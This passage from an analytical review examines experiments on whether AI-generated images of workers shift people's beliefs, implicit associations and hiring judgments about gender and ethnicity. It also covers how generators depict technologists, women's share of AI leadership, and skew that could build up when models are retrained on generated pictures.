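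Participants first completed 100 rounds of a choice task. Each round showed photographs of six people aged 30 to 40: a white man and woman, an Asian man and woman, and a Black man and woman. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then saw 100 sets of three pictures, for 1.5 seconds per set, and knew that AI had generated the pictures. The other half saw fractals, which are abstract geometric patterns. Everyone then repeated the choice task.

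| Person chosen | Before generated pictures | After generated pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| Any man | 53.7% | 58.4% | 49.2% | 47.8% |

The share of white men chosen rose by 5.8 points in the first group and fell by 1.1 points in the second. The difference of about 7 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13) corresponds to a standardised effect of 0.46. The interval is wide, but Glickman and Sharot replicated the result in a slightly different follow-up experiment.

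Participants' choices moved only about a ninth of the way from the original 32% towards the 85% they had seen in the pictures. These choices do not measure what share of managers participants believed were white men, because someone who thinks that white men are the largest group, at 40% of managers, could reasonably choose the white man every time.

AlDahoul and colleagues asked participants directly for percentages. In the gender experiment, participants saw six pictures of accountants, tailors or "math scientists", showing either six men or three men and three women, and then estimated what percentage of people in that job were men. In the ethnicity experiment, they saw chefs, dietitians or journalists, with either six white people or one person from each of six ethnic groups. In two further experiments, participants estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle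 Eastern women wear head coverings.

The uniform pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL. For the varied pictures of workers, the researchers retrained 12 versions of that model, one for each combination of six ethnic groups and two genders, and randomly selected a version for each picture. Like Varif.ai's sliders, this method sets the mix in advance, but it changes the model instead of the prompt.

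In all four experiments, people who saw varied pictures gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures. Uniform pictures raised the estimates in three experiments but, in the other, had no significant effect on the estimated share of white workers. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in a chart. AlDahoul and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect a medium standardised effect of 0.5, so they could have missed a smaller effect on estimates of ethnicity.

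The researchers describe a lower estimate as less biased, but it may not be more accurate. In the varied set for ethnicity, one person in six was white, far below the white share of most American occupations. Someone who used either set as a guide to the workforce could misjudge its makeup.

Telling participants that an artist, not AI, had created the pictures made no significant difference. The label did matter in another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, in which participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw biased answers. They adopted more of the bias when they believed the answers came from AI than when they believed the answers came from a person. People may trust AI to answer a question better than another participant would, but have no similar reason to trust an AI picture more than an artist's.

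### Implicit associations and preferences

Sim and colleagues tested whether pictures affect how strongly people associate men with exceptional intelligence. Participants thought they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a list that included 12 occupations with a strong gender stereotype, such as physicist and nurse, and saw four pictures from Stable Diffusion XL for each prompt. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women.

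Participants then took an implicit association test with words for men, women, brilliance and friendliness. A positive score means they sorted words faster when "he" and "genius" shared a key than when "she" and "genius" did. The table shows the average scores.

| Pictures of workers | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only objects | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| None, test only | – | 0.18 | – |
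| Four of four stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three of four stereotypical | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Four of four counter-stereotypic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotypical pictures did not raise the score. The confidence intervals are compatible with an increase of at most about 0.16 standard deviations, so a large effect from one short session is unlikely. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already too strong for such a brief exposure to increase it. Sets with equal numbers of men and women made no reliable difference either.

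The counter-stereotypic sets showed only women as physicists and only men as nurses. In Study 1, they lowered the score compared with pictures of objects, a standardised difference of 0.29. In Study 2, people who saw these sets scored lower than people who took only the test, but not reliably lower than people who saw objects. In Study 3, the effect disappeared.

A simple average of the three comparisons with the object group gives a reduction of about 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.24. A small reduction is possible, but these studies do not establish one. Sim and colleagues speculate that Study 3 failed because it ran in February 2025, soon after the US presidential inauguration, when participants may have been tired of news about diversity and AI. They did not test this explanation, and Study 1 may have overstated the effect by chance.

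None of the image sets in Study 1 changed how strongly participants agreed with statements such as the claim that a man is more likely than a woman to be a genius. In both Study 1 and Study 2, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. That correlation cannot show whether the pictures influenced their views or people with such views use generators more.

Participants in Study 3 also chose which policy image generators should follow. Accurate shares of women and men were the most popular choice, at 44%, followed by equal shares at 32%. Another 18% said it did not matter, 4% chose pictures with more women than men, and 1% chose exaggerated real-world gaps. The counter-stereotypic sets also showed men as nurses and receptionists, so the low support for pictures with more women than men is weak evidence of how people would judge those sets.

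Most women who had seen only objects preferred accuracy, but among women who had seen equal or counter-stereotypic pictures, preferences shifted towards equal shares. Men mostly preferred accuracy in every group. Pictures may therefore influence what some people want from a generator without changing their implicit associations.

### Ratings of real job applicants

Alvero and colleagues tested whether attractive generated faces make real people look worse by comparison. In an initial audit, they gave 27 systems prompts that did not mention appearance, collected 51,300 faces and had 550 Americans rate the attractiveness of a sample of them, along with photographs of real people, from 1 to 7.

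The photographs averaged 3.10. Images from all 23 systems with enough rated pictures scored higher, by 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5. The gap was 1.81 points for GPT Image 2 and 0.37 for Nano Banana Pro. For every system, software trained to predict attractiveness also gave higher scores to faces from prompts for white people than to faces from prompts for Black and Nigerian people, on both of the study's main measures.

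In the hiring experiment, participants rated applicants for a "Customer Success Associate" post. They rated four applicants first and then 20 more. The first four ratings showed how generous each participant was. Twelve of the 20 later applicants had the same real photographs for everyone. The other eight had unaltered photographs, lightly retouched versions of them or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. Each profile's written qualifications were the same for every group. The table shows how each group rated the 12 real applicants.

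| Rating of the same 12 applicants | Unaltered group | Retouched group | AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for hiring, 1 to 7 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Trustworthiness, 1 to 7 | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |

Adjusted for participants' ratings of the first four applicants, the AI group's scores were 0.15 points lower than the unaltered group's for suitability and 0.17 lower for trustworthiness. All three declines were statistically significant in the one-sided tests for a decline that Alvero and colleagues had planned. With two-sided tests and the same correction for multiple outcomes, only the result for trustworthiness would meet the usual 5% threshold.

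Participants rated applicants with AI faces slightly higher than those with unaltered photographs, by 0.16 points for suitability and 0.13 for trustworthiness. This fits the idea that real applicants suffered by comparison. But the real applicants' ratings did not reliably fall further as participants saw more AI faces, or when an AI face came immediately before a real one.

The experiment also cannot show which feature of the AI faces mattered. They differed from the photographs in polish and ethnic mix as well as attractiveness, and the retouching was too slight to provide a fair comparison. The researchers deliberately chose very attractive faces, with an average rating of 5.75, whereas no system in the audit averaged more than 5.16, so ordinary generated pictures may have a smaller effect.

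### When a changed guess is ordinary learning

These results can all be true because the studies measured different outcomes. A guess about who does a job is a belief about numbers. An implicit score measures how readily someone connects two ideas, even if they reject the stereotype. Attitudes, such as the view that women make worse leaders, are a third outcome. Someone could conclude from pictures that most financial managers are men and still think women do the job equally well.

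A changed guess may also be a reasonable response to a misleading sample. Glickman and Sharot similarly write that people who learn a bias from AI may be updating their beliefs rationally.

**Example (invented) – learning from ten pictures**

A viewer believes that 20% of chief executives are women, the average estimate in the study by Richter and colleagues. The viewer treats ten generated pictures as if they showed ten more real chief executives:

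new estimate = (women already counted + women in the pictures) ÷ (people already counted + 10)

The result depends on how firmly the viewer held the original belief. The table compares a viewer whose belief is as firm as if they had met 20 chief executives with one whose belief is as firm as if they had met 200.

| Women in the ten pictures | Belief based on 20 people | Belief based on 200 people |
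|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 30% | 21% |

This method works well if the pictures are a fair sample of chief executives, but the audited generators' pictures were not. The example also suggests why Vlasceanu and Amodio found such large changes for perukers and lapidaries. Their participants knew almost nothing about these jobs, so a few pictures could outweigh their earlier beliefs. Most people have seen many pictures of chief executives, so a short experiment would probably change their estimates less.

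Inaccurate pictures can make a belief more accurate. A set with equal numbers of women and men overstates women's share of chief executives, which is officially 31%. But the viewer in the example began with an estimate that was too low, and the equal set raised it to 30%. A set with no women made the estimate less accurate.

This kind of learning cannot explain the results of the hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues, because a generated face contains no information about another applicant's qualifications. Such learning also gives no reason to expect that people will change their attitudes.

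### Short sessions, demand effects and everyday viewing

Participants had very little exposure to AI images in these experiments. The generated managers were on screen for two and a half minutes in total, AlDahoul and colleagues showed six pictures, and the hiring experiment used eight AI faces. Years of regular exposure could have a larger effect, but the effect of a single session could also fade within hours.

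The evidence does not show which is more likely. In the experiment on sad and happy faces, participants became more biased over 300 rounds with a biased AI system, but they saw the system's answers to the task rather than pictures of workers. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long such effects last. Sim and colleagues retested some participants after about ten weeks, but they report the results only in an appendix and draw no conclusion from them in the article.

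Some of the changes may also be demand effects, which occur when participants guess a study's purpose and give the answers they think the researchers want. The risk is high in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments on jobs. Participants had to state the gender and ethnicity of each of the six people before estimating the percentage of men or white people in the job, which made the purpose fairly obvious. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered the same question before and after seeing pictures described as financial managers. The fractals control for repeating the task, but not for the hint that the pictures give about the expected answer.

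Some evidence suggests that demand effects are not the full explanation. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with help from accurate and biased algorithms. Both algorithms influenced them equally, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less. People can therefore absorb a bias without noticing it, although estimating dot movement is very different from judging who runs a company.

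The studies by Sim and colleagues and by Alvero and colleagues disguised their purpose better. Sim and colleagues told participants that they were testing a new product and used an implicit test, on which people find it harder to control their score than their answer to a direct question. The hiring experiment measured ratings of applicants whose own pictures had not changed. Of the effects in these two studies, one was inconsistent and the other was small. Demand effects could have inflated the results for direct guesses, but the difference could equally arise because the studies measured different outcomes.

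None of the experiments studied people who encounter the pictures in everyday life and make decisions with real consequences. The hiring choices were hypothetical. A company could run a field test by randomly varying the generated people on its recruitment page and recording who applies.

None of the four studies of generated images showed people images of chief executives or directors. The closest role was financial manager, and a viewer's choice of someone as a likely manager does not show whether the viewer would trust that person's decisions or accept their authority.

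## Images of technologists and beliefs about who governs technology

If image generators keep showing programmers and scientists as men, people may come to expect men to run technology companies, AI laboratories and the bodies that regulate them. There is good evidence that the generators show programmers as men, at least when a picture shows only one person. There is much less evidence for the rest of the argument, and none of the exposure experiments asked participants who they thought would or should govern technology.

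### How generators depict technical roles

Gupta and Brown compared four versions of Stable Diffusion, in which men made up 97–100% of the programmers depicted, 96–97% of the engineers and 82–99% of the scientists. In the United States, women hold 22% of programming jobs and 16% of engineering jobs. The amplification gap, which is women's share of the images minus their share of the jobs, was therefore −19 to −22 percentage points for programmers and −12 to −13 for engineers.

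Women's share of the images of scientists was 30 to 47 percentage points below their share of the broad official category, which is 48% female. It would be only 2 to 19 points below their share of physicists alone. The images clearly overrepresent men, but by how much depends on the kind of scientist they show.

OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed 16 men among 20 programmers. The 95% Wilson interval is about 58% to 92%, so this result is compatible with the share of men in the real workforce. For "a software engineer", Ding and colleagues found that 89.8% of more than 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL showed men, below the 97% that Gupta and Brown found for programmers in the same model.

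In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) found the opposite skew in one system. They generated 50 pictures for each of 30 roles with four models available in 2024, including Meta's Emu. The table shows the percentage of women in two of those roles.

| Model | Scientist | CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Cascade | 0 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4 | 0 |
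| Emu | 32 | 2 |
| DALL·E 3 | 76 | 78 |

DALL·E 3 also showed women in 65% of its pictures of "an AI researcher", although women held only about 26% of data and AI jobs in the survey that Hammad and Sowah cite. They give no percentage for data scientists in the text, but their sample images of data scientists from DALL·E 3 show only women. The 78% share of women in its pictures of chief executives is an exception, since most other audits found that image generators default to men for that role.

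The p-values in this study match samples of 100 pictures per role, but the study had only 50 per role, so they make the results look more certain than they are. With 50 pictures, the confidence interval for the share of women among AI researchers would be about 51% to 77%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the difference from the other models for scientists and chief executives.

Prompt rewriting probably explains much of the gap between Hammad and Sowah's results and those of *The Digital Mirror*. Hammad and Sowah used OpenAI's programming interface, which revised every prompt. In one case it changed "A Doctor" to a description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. *The Digital Mirror* used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT in spring 2024, and 272 of the 311 workers in its images were men. The two studies covered different roles, but the size of the gap suggests that a company can reverse a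 default without retraining the image model.

### One programmer or a team

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested two newer systems, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. They drew 25 prompts from lecture topics in university software engineering courses and generated ten pictures per prompt with each model. Two annotators agreed on the labels. Each cell below gives the number of men, women and people whose gender the annotators could not determine.

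| People shown | GPT Image 2 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, programming | 64, 0, 0 | 45, 0, 3 |
| Alone, working on databases, debugging or testing | 40, 0, 0 | 32, 3, 2 |
| Alone, designing user interfaces | 11, 9, 0 | 8, 4, 3 |
| Alone, using AI | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 |
| In groups, management | 42, 44, 0 | 60, 29, 20 |
| In groups, all subjects | 240, 212, 8 | 507, 156, 125 |

Outside interface design, all 114 people whom GPT Image 2 showed alone were men. Its groups were split almost evenly between men and women. A lecturer would probably get a man when asking for a programmer and a group with several women when asking for a software team.

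The two models gave completely different results for a lone person using AI. Each produced only ten such pictures, probably from a single prompt. Someone who uses AI also does not necessarily develop or control it. The 64 lone programmers came from only a few prompts too, so other wording might produce some women. OpenAI has released newer image models since this test.

A limited search found no audit of prompts for "an AI expert" or "a technology founder". Neither Gupta and Brown nor Hammad and Sowah included a regulator among the roles they tested. The evidence therefore concerns people who do technical work more than people who decide how others may use technology.

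### Who holds these positions

Men hold most senior positions in AI companies. In *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, Burleigh (2026) reports LinkedIn figures from 27 countries. Women held 13% of technology-related C-suite (top management) posts at AI companies. They made up 20% of heads of AI, 26% of directors of AI and 18% of "members of technical staff".

Carrier Management (2026) gives a comparison figure of about 19% for executives in other sectors. According to The Persistent, the 13% covers companies where at least a tenth of jobs are explicitly related to AI. The outlets describe the executives differently, and the 13% may leave out senior managers without technical duties, such as heads of finance.

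Other measures also show few women in top positions at AI companies. People Matters reports that women led four of the 50 AI companies on Forbes's 2026 list. In California, more than 40% of private AI companies had no women on their boards, according to Fortune (2025).

Women can be much better represented on bodies that advise on AI than in the leadership of AI companies. The United Nations appointed 19 women and 21 men to its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules, so its membership is weak evidence of who regulates AI. If one in ten of the people an image generator depicted were women, its images would be close to the leadership of AI companies but would greatly understate the share of women on this panel.

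### AI scientists in film

The association between AI and men is much older than image generators. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues examined 1,413 high-earning or prize-winning films from 1920 to 2020. Of these, 142 featured AI, and 86 showed or mentioned its creators. Only nine of the 116 creators, or 8%, were female.

That count includes companies, robots and other non-human characters. Seven of the 95 human creators, or 7%, were women, so the broad definition barely affects the result. The first female creator appeared in 1997. Cave and colleagues compare the films with an AI workforce that was 22% female in about 2020, which is a reasonable benchmark only for the most recent films.

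The films also linked AI with exceptional intelligence. Cave and colleagues classed 38 of the creators as geniuses, and 37 of those were male. Image generators also seem to link genius with men. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) cites research in which Midjourney and DALL·E showed mostly men when asked for "genius" or "brilliant" people.

This evidence doesn't prove that generators learned the association from films, since films and generators could both reflect the workforce and wider stereotypes. But it does mean that many viewers have seen the male AI genius in films long before they see a generated one. Generated pictures may therefore add little to an existing belief, as Sim and colleagues suggested for the association between men and brilliance.

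### From pictures to expectations

Generated images could affect who governs technology only if many people saw them and the images changed whom those people expect to be in charge. Those expectations would then have to influence who seeks power, who is trusted with it or who gets it.

Exposure to generated pictures of technologists is plausible but poorly measured. Alvero and colleagues describe generated pictures as an increasingly common part of the visual environment, but do not estimate how many people see them. OpenAI's figure of 4 billion pictures a week is the number generated, with no breakdown of how many show technologists or how many reach anyone besides the person who requested them. News photographs of actual company heads may also shape expectations about AI laboratories more than pictures of anonymous programmers do.

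The closest evidence on beliefs comes from AlDahoul and colleagues, who found that their pictures changed people's estimates of the share of men in jobs such as "math scientist". This evidence is indirect, because someone who thinks most mathematicians are men may still expect a woman to head a particular AI laboratory, or think that a woman should.

Designers also cannot count on an "AI-generated" label to make viewers more sceptical. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that AI portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) almost exclusively showed white men. In a separate experiment with 495 people, participants judged pictures of college students less biased when told the pictures were AI-generated. Pictures of older people did not produce this effect.

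A direct test would randomly assign people to see pictures of AI researchers who are either mostly men or evenly split between men and women. A few days later, participants would say whom they expected to lead an AI laboratory or a regulator, and whose decisions about AI they would trust. The delay would help separate a lasting change in belief from a guess based on the last few pictures.

### From expectations to ambition, trust and selection

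The argument that such images affect ambition rests mainly on older media. Cave and colleagues argue that films about male geniuses may discourage women from careers in AI. They cite a survey in which 63% of women working in STEM called Dana Scully, a scientist in the television series *The X-Files*, a role model. 21st Century Fox, the company behind the series, co-published the survey. The 63% figure covers only women already working in STEM, so it cannot show that the character changed anyone's career.

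Cave and colleagues also cite research by Bian and others, who found that messages about the importance of brilliance reduced women's interest in a field. This finding is closer to a causal explanation, but it concerns what people hear about a career, not the gender of the people shown in pictures of it. Whether a picture of a male programmer has the same effect is an open question.

The hiring experiment by Alvero and colleagues did not vary the gender mix of a technical role, so it is only weak evidence that pictures of mostly men would make people trust female technology leaders less.

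The claim that images affect who gets selected has somewhat better support. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's image-search study, the mix of pictures affected hypothetical hiring choices for unfamiliar jobs. But a board that appoints a chief executive knows much more about the candidates than the study's participants did, and may have known them for years.

Formal rules can also limit the influence of popular expectations. The UN chose its panel from more than 2,600 applicants, and its criteria included gender balance as well as expertise. An organisation that selects leaders this way could appoint many women even if the public expected men, though those expectations could still affect who applies.

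AI can influence who gets technical work even without generating images. In another experiment, Entezami and colleagues had three language models assign fictional students to software teams. Some students had skills that suited both core development and interface design. With those skills held constant, all three models were more likely to choose core development for students with male names, with odds ratios from 1.43 to 2.81. If an instructor relied on such assignments, they could affect students' technical careers more than the pictures on lecture slides do.

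### Whether generated pictures make later models more skewed

If developers train new image generators on pictures made by earlier ones, each model could pass on its skew and add to it. Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) presents this feedback as one of four ways AI systems harm women. Its summary describes no retraining experiment and does not estimate how much generated material current training sets contain.

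Adding a generator's output to the next training set increases the skew if the generator shows women less often than its training pictures do, or if people mostly publish the pictures that fit the stereotype. If the generator showed women exactly as often as its training pictures do, adding its output would leave women's share unchanged.

**Example (invented) – retraining on a mixture**

Women appear in 20% of human-made pictures of programmers. Each generator shows women 4 percentage points less often than its training set does. Developers then train the next generator on a mixture, in which f is the fraction of generated pictures:

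women's share of the next training set = (1 − f) × 20% + f × women's share of the last generator's pictures

| Generated fraction of each new training set | Women shown by the first generator | After one retraining | After many retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 15.6% | about 15.6% |
| 50% | 16% | 14% | 12% |
| 100% | 16% | 12% | 0% |

The assumed amplification of 4 points is close to the adjusted figure of 4.35 points that Seshadri and colleagues measured. The skew stays almost constant when generated pictures are a small fraction of the training set and the rest are fresh human-made ones, but women eventually disappear when every picture is generated. The loop could also raise women's share of the next training set if that set included DALL·E 3's pictures of scientists, which show mostly women.

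An experiment that trained each model only on its predecessor's pictures would match the last row, so it would probably exaggerate the danger for developers who keep adding human-made pictures. Developers can also remove pictures or give some more weight, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. A realistic experiment would vary the share of generated pictures, filter pictures as developers do, and compare each new model with one trained only on human-made pictures.
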